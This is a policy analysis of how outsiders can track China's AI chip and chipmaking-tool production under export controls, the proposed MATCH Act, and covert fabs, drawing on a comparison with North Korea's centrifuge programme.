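If the highest serial number among ten Ascend chips were 550,000, that would suggest Huawei had made about 605,000. Huawei could easily prevent this estimate by using random serial numbers or numbering its exports separately. Exported chips might also be a poor sample because they all came from the same few batches.

The importing government's willingness to share information would matter more than these technical methods. A country that wants access to Nvidia chips has a reason to tell the United States about its Huawei Ascend chips. A country has much less reason to share its records if it chose Huawei because it couldn't get Nvidia chips or didn't want the US conditions attached to them.

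## Do tighter tool controls make tracking less reliable?

Outsiders know far more about a tool that a Chinese fab bought from ASML than about one it bought from Naura. Critics of US export controls say restrictions on foreign tools push fabs towards domestic ones. If so, each new restriction could leave trackers knowing less about Chinese chip output, even if it also reduced that output.

The argument has four steps. A fab that can't buy a foreign tool, or fears losing access to it, buys a Chinese one. The Chinese toolmaker uses the money and experience to build a better machine. Foreign toolmakers then lose customers they were still allowed to serve. Losing those customers also means losing the sales and service records and the ability to threaten to cut off supply.

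### Did controls create demand for Chinese tools?

Individual companies provide good evidence for the first step, that tighter controls push Chinese fabs toward domestic tools. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) argues that without US controls, especially those of October 2022, Chinese fabs would have stayed reluctant to use inferior domestic tools. YMTC has operated without US tools or servicing since 2022. CXMT lost access to US tools in January 2025 and has become an important site for domestic toolmakers to develop their equipment. The article predicts that by 2028, half the tools in every new Chinese fab could be domestic, even without government support.

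YMTC lost US tools earlier than CXMT did, and its 70% target for domestic tools is twice the industry's 35%. But the comparison is rough, because YMTC mainly makes 3D NAND flash memory, which relies heavily on etching and deposition, where Chinese tools are strongest. It would probably use a higher share of domestic tools than a logic fab even if both had lost US suppliers at the same time.

Comparing types of tool suggests that demand alone isn't enough to produce domestic substitutes. The Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, which gave Chinese chipmakers a strong reason to want a domestic one. Seven years later, China has a prototype that produces light but has not made any chips. Domestic toolmakers have made much more progress in etching and deposition, even though many Chinese fabs could still buy foreign machines for those steps.

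The best evidence on cause and effect comes from older controls. Forbes India's *How US trade sanctions fueled China's innovation surge* describes a study by economists Xueyue Liu, Yu Liu, Alexey Makarin and Jaya Wen of US restrictions from 2007 on goods such as jet engines, hydraulic fluids and certain ball bearings. Because the US government had removed some items from its list after public comments and an official review, the economists could compare restricted goods with similar goods that were nearly restricted. Chinese research spending and patenting rose in response to the controls, which may also have reduced supply in the short run.

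This applies only loosely to fab tools, because a patent doesn't guarantee a working machine and a scanner is much harder to copy than a ball bearing. The two groups of goods may also have differed from the start. If US manufacturers won exemptions for products that China could already make or buy elsewhere, Chinese companies would have had less reason to do new research on them, and the comparison would exaggerate the effect of controls.

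The more recent claim reported in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, September 2026) has weaker support. It rests on a Morgan Stanley count of 229 share listings on Shanghai's Star Market. Companies tied to chokepoint technologies made up about one in five of listings in 2026, up from less than one in ten in 2022. The count has no comparison group, and Chinese regulators influence which companies can list. A successful share sale also doesn't show that a company has a tool fabs want.

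CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* gives three reasons why Chinese buyers of ordinary chips are switching to domestic ones. They want protection against future controls, the government is pressing them to switch, and domestic products have improved. The same reasons probably apply to tools. Because they all operate at once, the rise in the domestic share of tool sales since 2021 doesn't show how much the controls contributed.

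### Have foreign toolmakers lost their customers?

The third step was not yet visible in total sales by 2024. Chinese companies bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest foreign toolmakers that year, 66% more than in 2022, even though controls were tightening, according to CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025).

Much of this was probably stockpiling. The Netherlands waited until September 2024 to widen its controls on DUV and measuring tools, which gave Chinese fabs about two years to buy ahead, according to the American Enterprise Institute report *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026). Fabs that fear controls can therefore buy more foreign tools for a while, which adds to foreign sales records.

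ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its net sales in 2026, down from 29.1% in 2025 (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). There are still too few Chinese-made scanners to explain much of that fall.

Trackers have also lost information for reasons unrelated to tool sales. American Affairs reports that China's semiconductor association advised its members in 2024 to be careful when talking to foreigners. The Commerce Ministry also put TechInsights on its Unreliable Entities List over the firm's reporting on chips that Huawei designed and TSMC made. Huawei, which is private and publishes much less than SMIC, has been building its own fabs in Shenzhen. Outsiders would know less about these fabs than about SMIC's even if every scanner in them came from ASML.

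### The case for a full ban

CNAS, a US think tank, wants to stop all immersion DUV sales to China. It says it is too late to worry that tighter controls will speed up substitution, because China has been trying to build its own AI supply chain for over a decade. New restrictions wouldn't change that goal, but they could delay China in reaching it. Domestic lithography machines take years to become commercially useful, and until then China needs foreign ones to expand production.

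Foreign machines may also help China build their replacements. Fabs use them to train engineers and earn money, and some share the machines' settings with local toolmakers. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* compares this with Tesla's experience in China, where the company helped build up local suppliers of electric-car parts that now also serve its competitors. Many of Tesla's early Chinese employees reportedly went to work for rivals. CSIS doesn't claim that export controls would definitely have prevented this. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, fairly open chip sales before 2018 earned money for US companies and also helped China develop some competitive products.

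Fedasiuk and Torres argue that there is still a large lead to protect. They estimate that China currently has 1–2% of the US-led chip industry's capacity. But they think China's several hundred DUV machines can almost certainly print the 1.6 million processor dies Huawei wants in 2026. CNAS adds that large numbers of slower chips can make up for poorer quality, especially in a country that is adding energy supply quickly.

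Neither report assesses what trackers would lose. Their reasoning implies that this loss matters less than how many chips China can make, since a perfect record of ASML's sales doesn't stop a fab from using the machines. That reasoning works for a government that only wants to keep China behind, but less well for one that wants to verify a limit on AI chips, because a smaller total could still include many chips that nobody can account for.

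Even a government that only wants to keep its lead needs to know how quickly Chinese production is growing. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares US computing power with the total available to Chinese companies in 2030:

| US policy on chips and rented computing | US lead if Chinese chip production grows slowly | US lead if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| More permissive | 5 times | 3 times |
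| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

These scenarios don't test a ban on tools, but they show why visibility matters to supporters of controls. Under strict enforcement, the US lead could differ by more than a factor of three depending on Chinese production, and a government that couldn't measure that production wouldn't know how large the lead was.

### The case for continued sales

ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argued in October 2026 that tighter restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines, Zhang reports. A new scanner company needs customers who will put up with breakdowns while it improves its product. Few fabs would accept them if they could buy a faster, more reliable machine from ASML. On this view, each ASML sale denies a Chinese competitor revenue and experience.

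The sales also help pay for the research that keeps foreign toolmakers ahead. IO+ reports that a ban on selling to and servicing Chinese fabs could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron get a larger share of their revenue from China than ASML does, according to the Hindustan Times. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* cites a 2024 New York Fed study that found significant costs for the US companies whose technology the controls are meant to protect. That study supports the concern about lost revenue, but it doesn't show that Chinese toolmakers have caught up as a result.

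The Dutch government also objects to the United States deciding what a Dutch company may sell. Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said on a visit to Beijing in November that he wanted to stop the proposed US law from passing, and the European Commission has called on lawmakers to drop it. A ban would affect more than AI, since China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips. The Hindustan Times warns that China couldn't expand that production without new DUV machines.

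ASML and the Dutch government have a financial interest in continued sales, but the argument about customers is still plausible. It is weaker for etchers and cleaning machines, because Chinese officials already tell fabs to buy domestic ones even when foreign ones are available. For scanners on advanced lines, the argument is stronger, because officials relax the rule where no adequate Chinese machine exists. Banning ASML's scanners would therefore create demand for Chinese machines in the one area where state orders have created little so far.

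The two sides also disagree about history, partly because they mean different things by substitution. Chinese governments have supported domestic chipmaking for decades, but they didn't always aim for self-reliance. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* recounts that in 2000 the information industry minister, Hu Qili, called building an industry without foreign cooperation "absolutely impossible". American Affairs also rejects the claim that China always pursued self-reliance aggressively. State support came before the 2022 controls, but the controls gave many fabs a much stronger reason to buy domestic tools.

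Lifting the controls probably wouldn't reverse the change. Fabs now have state orders to follow, and they know that Washington could impose restrictions again. Oxford Economics' *US chip exports unlikely to derail China's local production push* reaches a similar conclusion about finished chips. Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting US leadership, so the United States should combine targeted restrictions with investment in its own industry.

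### What would the MATCH Act change?

The MATCH Act would put much of the proposed ban into US law. It covers immersion DUV machines among other tools, and tells US officials to seek matching controls from allied countries before extending US restrictions to their companies. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) sets a faster timetable than the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a revised text that a House member offered in April:

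| | Senate bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| First review of tools and fabs | 60 days after the law takes effect | 90 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Servicing at listed fabs | Licence needed, with a policy of refusal | Licence needed, apparently with a presumption of refusal |

The original House bill gave allies 150 days and named five Chinese companies as restricted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The Senate bill lists CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC as warranting comprehensive controls. The House substitute would expire after five years.

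Either version could lead to another rush of purchases. Chinese fabs would have five to ten months to order machines before US rules reached the remaining foreign suppliers, unless allied governments acted sooner. Both texts mention the risk of stockpiling, and if officials extend the deadline, they must report what they have done to prevent it. ASML would at least have records of those last sales.

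The bill could also give the US government a regularly updated list of advanced Chinese fabs. US officials would have to review covered fabs every year and report to Congress on who owns or operates them. Under the House substitute, they would have to consider subsidiaries and affiliates. The Senate version requires only a public notice that officials have sent the list to Congress, so independent researchers might learn very little.

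The bill could also slow substitution directly because it covers components as well as complete tools. The House substitute names DUV light sources, optics and lasers as possible chokepoints. Aishengna's production depends on Japanese suppliers. If Japan stopped those shipments too, Aishengna would find it harder to meet the demand created by a ban on ASML. Trackers would also lose the parts makers' records, which are among the few foreign sources of evidence about Chinese scanners.

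The Senate bill's countrywide controls exempt existing fabs in China that foreign companies own and operate. Foreign toolmakers could keep records from those sites, but such records would reveal little about the fabs that make Huawei's chips.

Congress had not decided by early December 2026 whether to include the MATCH Act in the annual defence bill. The House had passed its version of the bill in July by 216 votes to 212, after the Senate's version had stalled (Gungor and Guldogan, 2026, *US House passes defense authorization bill*). In November three House committee chairmen called on Congress to add the act, and a spokeswoman for its lead Senate sponsor said she expected it to be included. The Hindustan Times reported in December that lawmakers would decide within weeks and that allies would get eight months to comply. Eight months matches either the House deadline or the Senate deadline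 with its full extension.

### What happens if ASML stops servicing machines?

A servicing ban could affect output sooner than a sales ban, because it applies to machines that fabs already use. CNAS expects China's immersion scanners to deteriorate significantly within a year without ASML's regular maintenance, though some could last up to 30 years with it. China also has few experienced lithography engineers, so CNAS argues that China would have to choose between repairing old scanners and developing new ones.

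That one-year estimate is uncertain because Chinese fabs have already used independent engineers and second-hand parts to keep older ASML machines running, although CNAS says only ASML can provide the specialised maintenance. The fabs could also repair scanners with parts from other scanners or from unused machines in their stockpiles. Newer models that need ASML's software or specialised parts would probably be harder to keep running without ASML.

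YMTC has continued to operate and plan new products since losing US servicing in 2022, so a rapid shutdown of US etching and deposition tools seems less likely. This is weak evidence about scanners, because ASML continued to service machines in China.

Ending ASML's service would remove considerable information about how many scanners are running. Suppose a fab has 20 scanners and ASML's service records show that 16 are normally running. A year after service ends, the fab might have stripped half of the 20 for parts, leaving 10 running, or Chinese engineers might have got 18 running. An analyst who still assumed 16 would overestimate the number by 60% if it were 10 and underestimate it by 11% if it were 18.

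Governments would lose this information only if they had been asking ASML for it. They could instead allow servicing under a licence that required regular reports on each machine's location and use. But the MATCH Act's policy is to refuse such licences, so ASML would have little reason to apply and governments would receive few reports.

A servicing ban could also help Chinese scanner makers. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography expert, told the Hindustan Times that the machines would probably pass to Aishengna, which could hire ASML's local staff, take the scanners apart and study their data. This is a prediction, but the incentive is clear because hundreds of expensive machines would need a new service company. Aishengna could gain experience from them before its own scanners were good enough for production.

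Governments would also lose some of their leverage. While ASML services Chinese fabs, the Dutch government can threaten to end that service. If the service ends and a Chinese company keeps the machines running instead, resuming ASML's service would be a much smaller concession in later negotiations.

### Two paths to 2031

A simple calculation shows how a full ban could reduce both output and coverage. Coverage here means the share of chips made on scanners with a foreign sales record, whether or not anyone knows where the finished chips are. The calculation starts at the end of 2026 with 340 foreign immersion scanners and AI chip production of 1.5 million a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate. It assumes that output rises and falls with total scanner capacity.

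If sales continue, Chinese fabs buy 40 foreign scanners a year, less than half the number they bought in 2024. They also install 20 Chinese machines a year, each half as fast as an ASML machine. After five years they have 540 foreign scanners and 100 domestic ones, which together have the capacity of 590 ASML machines.

A full ban ends foreign sales and servicing. The table varies the number of Chinese machines and the condition of the old foreign ones:

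| Path | Foreign scanners running in 2031 | Domestic scanners | AI chips a year | Coverage | Chips from domestic scanners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued sales | 540 | 100 | 2.6 million | 92% | 220,000 |
| Ban; weak domestic response; half the old fleet idle | 170 | 100 | 1.0 million | 77% | 220,000 |
| Ban; strong domestic response; half the old fleet idle | 170 | 300 | 1.4 million | 53% | 660,000 |
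| Ban; strong domestic response; old fleet still running | 340 | 300 | 2.2 million | 69% | 660,000 |

All the inputs are illustrative, but the ban lowers coverage in every case. It also reduces total output, though the number of chips from unrecorded scanners triples if the domestic response is strong. These percentages overstate how useful coverage would be under a ban, because ASML would no longer know which of its old scanners were running.

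Continued sales don't solve the tracking problem either. Even with them, domestic scanners make 220,000 chips a year by 2031. That is more than Barnett's upper figure of 100,000 for a frontier training run, although Chinese chips may be slower than the ones he had in mind.

To keep total output unchanged under the ban, Chinese toolmakers would have to supply about 500 half-speed scanners in five years if the old fleet kept running, or about 840 if half of it stopped. Aishengna planned only 20 machines for 2027, and ASML shipped 131 immersion scanners worldwide in 2025. A full ban would therefore probably reduce China's total chipmaking capacity over those five years, unless Chinese machines improved much faster than expected.

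AI chip output might not fall with overall chipmaking capacity. Most of China's immersion scanners make memory or ordinary chips, so the government could tell fabs to move some of them to AI processors. If fabs doubled the share of capacity used for AI, China would make 2.8 million AI chips a year under a ban with a strong domestic response and a half-idle scanner fleet. That is slightly more than the table shows for continued sales. Carmakers and appliance makers would face much of the resulting chip shortage, and foreign tool records wouldn't show the change.

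Memory supply could matter more than any of these assumptions. If China had only enough suitable memory for 1 million AI chips a year, a ban on new logic scanners would reduce coverage without reducing the number of finished AI chips, until memory production caught up.

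## Could a state make AI chips in an undeclared factory?

All the estimates so far assume that outsiders know which fabs exist. A state that made its own tools could in principle build a fab that nobody abroad knew about. No international agreement requires China to declare its fabs, so "undeclared" here means that the state hides the fab's existence or purpose.

A completely hidden fab that makes AI chips is possible but unlikely for now. A state that wanted secret AI chips could more easily make them in a known fab.

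### Three ways to hide chip production

The state could hide the whole fab. It could also lie about what a known fab makes, for example by describing AI processors as phone processors. Or it could admit that the fab makes AI chips but underreport how many.

Under-reporting is the most plausible method, because the state only has to falsify numbers. In the earlier example, a fab making 20,000 wafers a month produced 720,000 Ascend 910Cs a year at a 40% yield and 360,000 at 20%. If it had the higher yield but reported the lower one, inspectors could count every scanner and wafer correctly and still miss half the chips. The missing chips would need about 2.9 million memory stacks, so inspectors could detect the false report from memory records, but only if the memory maker wasn't under-reporting too.

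Secret AI chips would also take up little capacity in a fab declared to make something else. CSIS's figures imply about six working 910Cs per wafer, so 100,000 chips a year would take about 1,400 wafers a month, or 7% of the same fab's capacity. But anyone who saw a finished wafer could tell which chip it held, because the 910C's dies are several times larger than a phone processor. The state would run less risk by reporting a false yield, because working and faulty dies look much the same until someone tests them.

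To hide a whole fab, a state would have to conceal a large building, its supplies and its workers for years. China has little reason to do that now, since SMIC can keep its AI chip output private without lying. China would have more reason under a treaty that capped production, or if it expected a rival to sabotage its known fabs.

### What a fab shows to outsiders

| Sign | How outsiders could notice it | If every tool is Chinese |
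|---|---|---|
| Construction | Satellite images, permits, contractors | Still visible |
| Power | Substations and power lines, utility records | Still visible, though the state controls the records |
| Water treatment | Tanks, pipes and waste-water plants | Still visible |
| Gases and chemicals | Storage tanks, deliveries, foreign suppliers' sales | Tanks remain; foreign sales records disappear if the suppliers are also Chinese |
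| Specialised staff | Job adverts, recruiters, former colleagues | Mostly remains, but no foreign service engineers visit |
| Tool deliveries | Toolmakers' accounts, customs entries, export licences | Lorries still arrive, but no foreign company has a record |

Domestic chipmaking tools would therefore remove the most precise evidence of an advanced fab. Satellite images would still show tanks and power lines, but fabs that make chips for cars have those too, and China has many such fabs and keeps building more. The best way to disguise an advanced fab is probably to pass it off as an ordinary one, which would mean lying about what a known building makes rather than hiding the building.

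In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded the readiness of methods for monitoring chip fabs. They gave their top grade, which means there is no technological hurdle, to watching for new fabs and to checking by satellite or electricity use that a fab has shut down. Inspecting a working fab got only a medium grade. They call the grades preliminary, but the order makes sense. A closed fab uses much less power than a working one, but a working fab looks much the same from outside whether it makes phone chips or AI chips.

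### Can a covert fab make frontier AI chips?

Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten say it can't, at least for now. Their July 2026 paper, *How to Catch a GPU*, starts from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an AI agreement must be under some form of control. They divide the task into three problems:

- preventing escape, which means stopping anyone from using monitored chips to break the rules
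- preventing uncontrolled acquisition, which means making sure that every new chip goes to a monitored site
- detecting hidden capacity, which means finding the chips that are already somewhere else

For each problem, they ask what happens as dangerous AI needs less computing power and smaller sites start to matter. They expect the first two problems to remain manageable. As a last resort, someone can cut the power to a monitored site, and governments can halt production at the few critical fabs, packagers and memory makers.

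Detecting hidden capacity is the first part of compute governance to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably pick out data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, largely because of their cooling equipment. One classifier they cite recognised every data centre above that size in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 100 H100s would fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think outsiders can rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if its owner is actively hiding it.

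They say covert fabs can't make frontier AI chips because the necessary facilities are too large and complex to build secretly. They expect this to hold for the next few years but give no calculation. They accept that covert fabs will become feasible as the computing power needed for a violation falls. Even then, they argue, a secret data centre would be harder to find than the fab that supplied it.

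Their wider case for controlling production depends on a few foreign companies dominating EUV machines, advanced packaging and HBM. That case holds for chips as good as Nvidia's latest, but is much weaker for Huawei's. SMIC already makes Ascend dies without EUV, Huawei can package them, and the 950PR appears not to need HBM. According to MERICS, a German research institute, CXMT has also become the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker by capacity and has signalled that it wants to make HBM. China can therefore already carry out every step of making some useful AI chips, though often with foreign tools and in fabs that outsiders know about.

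The argument from size is better, but the number of scanners isn't the main obstacle. If each wafer needs 40 exposures, 1,400 wafers a month need 56,000 exposures. An ASML scanner that can expose 250 wafers an hour and is available 60% of the month could do that in about half its available time. A Chinese scanner at half the speed would fall just short. Chinese chipmakers have reportedly stockpiled scanners, so one missing scanner would be hard to notice.

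But besides a scanner, a fab needs at least one of every other kind of tool, a cleanroom, a steady supply of pure chemicals, and engineers who have already made the process work. SMIC had all of these, and still reportedly only about 20% of its 910C dies worked fully. A secret team would probably do worse at first. At a yield of 5%, it would need four times as many wafers, about two ASML scanners, and more of everything else. Koopmanschap and Barten are therefore probably right about the present, but more because of the skills and range of tools required than because EUV machines and packaging are concentrated abroad.

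Their paper also doesn't cover how the United States and China would check each other's compliance, which matters a great deal for China. It assumes that each country carries out the controls properly. But a rule that halts production at any fab nobody can track works only if somebody knows the fab exists.

A hidden fab would also undermine their way of estimating the maximum size of a secret data centre. They start from an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to an owner. They expect further work to trace many of the rest, leaving around a million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The 20.2 million wouldn't include chips from an undeclared fab, so the true limit would be higher.

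Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow. If a state replaced all its foreign suppliers, the chain could remain narrow but be entirely under one government's control. They recommend whistleblower programmes and interviews as well, which they think could check claims about chip production. Those methods don't depend on who made the chipmaking tools, and much of what outsiders know about China's most sensitive chip projects has come from insiders.

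### Huawei-linked factories in Shenzhen

Three chip factories in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen, show how much outsiders can learn about a site whose owners say little. Construction there began in 2022. By 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, was warning that Huawei was building a hidden network of chip factories. Evertiq's *Huawei's building a secret chip manufacturing network* reports the association's claims that Huawei had bought at least two factories, was building three more and was receiving about $30 billion in state support.

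The Financial Times gave a much fuller account in May 2025. According to OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China*, it relied on people familiar with the matter, visits near the sites and satellite images. The three factories had the same distinctive style. heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* describes images from 2022 and April 2025 that show how much the complex had grown.

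It wasn't clear from the images who ran the buildings. The newspaper attributed one fab to Huawei and the others to the toolmaker SiCarrier and the memory company SwaySure, but DIGITIMES reports that sources thought the supposed Huawei fab was more likely SwaySure's. Company records don't resolve such disputes either. Sinocities' *China's chip cities* notes that SiCarrier's registered owner is an investment company belonging to the city of Shenzhen, while the US Commerce Department lists "Huawei Starlight Engineering Department" as one of SiCarrier's aliases.

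DIGITIMES reports that one SwaySure fab uses only Chinese tools from SiCarrier. If so, outsiders found the building without foreign tool records, then disagreed about its purpose. But the claim is doubtful for an advanced production line, because Chinese immersion scanners were still prototypes in 2025. The fab may have been running a trial line or a simpler process.

SiCarrier was little known until March 2025, when it showed 13 types of chipmaking equipment at a trade fair in China, according to MERICS. It showed them because it wanted customers. A toolmaker that supplied only a secret fab could stay away from trade fairs.

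The Guanlan sites are evidence that large fabs are hard to hide. They attracted public warnings within about a year and detailed press coverage within three. But they are in a suburb of a big city, and their owners seem to have tried to hide only who was behind them, not the buildings themselves. A state trying to hide a fab could build it somewhere less visible or inside an existing industrial complex.

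### The secret EUV project

China did try to hide its EUV project, also in Shenzhen. Potkin (2025) reports in *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West* that recruits worked under false names and carried matching identity cards. Huawei isolated its teams so that none knew what the others were doing. Employees on its semiconductor teams often slept at work during the week, and those with more sensitive tasks had restricted phone access. Intermediary companies sometimes bought parts to hide the real customer from suppliers.

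The project stayed secret for months after the team finished a prototype in early 2025. The prototype filled nearly an entire factory floor, but Reuters didn't report its existence until that December, when people who knew about the project described its location, staff, parts and target dates. There were also some public signs. A former ASML light-source expert's team in Shanghai had filed eight patents on EUV light in 18 months, and an institute in Changchun was openly offering lithography researchers "uncapped" salaries.

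A hidden fab would have to stay secret for longer than a laboratory, since it would need to run every day for years, with frequent deliveries and a changing workforce. Suppose 1,000 people know what the fab makes, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of telling an outsider in any year. The chance of at least one leak is then about 63% in the first year and 95% over three years. If each person's chance is one in 10,000, the chances of a leak are about 10% and 26%. Nobody knows the actual probability for a guarded site in China, and a leak would expose the fab only if it reached someone who believed it.

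We also can't tell from the EUV project how often such secrets come out, because outsiders only know about the ones that did. Reuters drew on people who knew the project was using restricted parts from Nikon and Canon, and on listings for auctions of old ASML machines. A project that used only Chinese parts would leave fewer such leads, so investigators would depend more on insiders.

### When North Korea made its own centrifuge parts

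Governments trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have already dealt with a state that replaced foreign parts with its own. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed to separate out the slightly lighter atoms used in reactor fuel and bombs. For years, outsiders followed some countries' centrifuge programmes partly by tracking the parts those countries bought.

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT, thinks that approach has largely stopped working. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly all states can make a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technological barrier had slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. The hard part now is running a research programme, and difficulty doing so seems to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq.

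A finished centrifuge plant is also difficult to find. It can occupy an ordinary-looking industrial building and use about 160 watts per square metre, similar to a food services facility (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008, *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*), so infrared cameras can't pick it out. Older gaseous-diffusion plants used about 10,000 watts per square metre. Iran's centrifuge programme ran in secret for more than 15 years before people outside government exposed it in 2002.

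North Korea's centrifuge program is the closest parallel to chip substitution. In the early 2000s, news reports and unclassified documents showed the country importing large numbers of centrifuge parts, but observers saw few imports after that, according to Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *U.S. experts*. In November 2010, North Korea showed the American nuclear expert Siegfried Hecker a plant with 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site. 38 North's *North Korea's Nuclear Enrichment* (2011) notes that North Korea had built the plant secretly at a site where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had previously monitored a building.

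In 2013 Kemp and the arms control expert Joshua Pollack offered an explanation for the missing imports. They found signs in North Korean scientific journals, news reports and propaganda that the country could already make its own vacuum pumps, magnetic bearings, special steel and other key items, or was learning to. Pollack thought domestic production had begun by 2009. According to the Star Tribune, he told a conference that outsiders would no longer be able to spot an expansion through foreign purchases, and could never be very confident that they knew where all the centrifuges were.

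David Albright and Olli Heinonen called these conclusions "likely incorrect, or at least overstated", according to AFP's *US think tank disputes NKorea nuclear progress report* (2013). Their institute had learned that North Korea was still importing computer-controlled machine tools from China, and it suspected that a machine in one of the photographs came from Europe. Pollack himself was more cautious, writing in *North Korean Flow-Forming Lathes* that North Korea had "perhaps" mastered production at home. Heinonen (2020) later considered it likely that the country was relying increasingly on its own industry.

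Both sides could have been partly right. North Korea could have been making centrifuge parts at home on imported machine tools, just as a Chinese toolmaker can build a scanner with imported lenses. Its purchases would still have left a trail, but a less informative one, because machine tools can make many things besides centrifuges. On its own, the drop in imports could have meant production at home, better smuggling or a large stockpile, and a drop in sales of foreign scanners to China would be similarly ambiguous.

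Outsiders have kept learning about North Korea's plants in other ways, with mixed results:

| Site or event | How outsiders learned of it | What went wrong or remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected second plant, Kangson | A defector | It had allegedly run for years, and analysts disagreed about its purpose |
| New type of centrifuge, 2024 | Photographs that North Korea published | Outsiders had to wait for the state to publish them |
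| Second enrichment plant at Yongbyon, 2026 | Published photographs matched with satellite images | The IAEA identified it only after a visit by Kim Jong Un |
| Extension at Yongbyon, autumn 2026 | Monitoring without access to the site | The IAEA could describe the outside but not the equipment inside |

The uncertainty over Kangson, a suspected uranium enrichment site in North Korea, suggests that an undeclared fab could be hard to identify from satellite images. The Institute for Science and International Security's *On the Question of Another North Korean Centrifuge Plant* traced the first information about the site to a defector and said the institute hadn't located it. 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020) later examined satellite images of a building and argued that it more likely made centrifuge components. The IAEA now considers Kangson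 an enrichment site, and reported that a new annex there seemed to have started operating in January 2026. The agency has had no inspectors in the country since 2009, so it hasn't confirmed this on the ground.

Outsiders can depend heavily on what a state wants to publicise, as photographs of North Korea's enrichment plants show. 38 North's *First Look at North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Capabilities* (2024) describes the first published images of the centrifuges, which differed from the centrifuges Hecker had seen. In 2026 the IAEA used photographs of Kim's June visit to identify a two-storey building at Yongbyon as a second enrichment plant, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*.

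Known sites are much easier to follow than undeclared ones. The agency's head said in November that work on another extension at Yongbyon had started in mid-September and that the outside was complete by late October (The Straits Times, *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility*, 2026). An analyst watching SMIC's sites could probably spot a new building just as quickly, but would have much more trouble finding a converted warehouse that nobody had mentioned, or working out which chips the new building made.

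### Where the comparison with centrifuges fails

The most obvious difference between a centrifuge plant and a chip factory is size. *Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* describes a plant that covers about 500 square metres and draws about 200 kilowatts. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes Kemp's estimate that a plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year might cost as little as $20 million. Such a plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator. At that price, SMIC's capital spending in 2024 would have paid for about 365 of them.

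A fab also needs more suppliers than a centrifuge plant. A centrifuge plant consists largely of one machine repeated hundreds or thousands of times, so a state that can make the parts for one centrifuge can make more. A fab needs many different machines, each with its own lenses, pumps, lasers or chemicals. Kemp studied about 20 national centrifuge programmes, whereas only ASML has ever sold EUV scanners. Substitution will therefore probably take longer for chips. More companies would also have to keep the secret, though in China they would all be subject to the same government.

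After making the chips, a state would also have to hide their use. A bomb needs a limited amount of uranium, which a state can store without much power. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts for as long as they are running, which is 50 times as much as the small centrifuge plant. To hide them, the state could spread the chips among small sites or mix them with legal ones in a declared data centre.

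China also has advantages that North Korea lacks. It has far more factories among which to hide an undeclared one, and plenty of ordinary reasons to build fabs, train engineers and order chemicals. Chipmaking resembles civilian uranium enrichment in that respect. Wood and colleagues note that a plant built to fuel one power reactor could make enough uranium for dozens of bombs a year, and that its operators could start converting it to weapons use within days.

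Epoch AI assumes about five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. If a known fab switched from phone processors to AI chips, inspectors who visited every month might therefore see the large dies before the first chips were finished. If inspectors came only once a year, the fab could make several months' worth of AI chips and go back to phone processors before the next visit.

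## Which kinds of monitoring would survive full substitution?

Under full substitution, China would make all its own AI chips, memory and tools, so there would be no foreign sales or service records to check. Outsiders would be left with monitoring that the Chinese government agrees to and observation that doesn't need its consent. Frequent inspections could catch a fab that switched to AI chips for a few months, but foreign inspectors can enter a Chinese fab only if China lets them in.

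Scher and Thiergart rated how ready many of these methods are. "High" means they know of no major technological hurdle. "Medium" means fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. The times cover designing a method and putting it into use.

| Method | Needs foreign suppliers? | Needs the state's consent? | Rating by Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras and stock audits in fabs | No | Yes | High, under 1 year |
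| Joint monitoring of data-centre gates | No | Yes | High, under 2 years |
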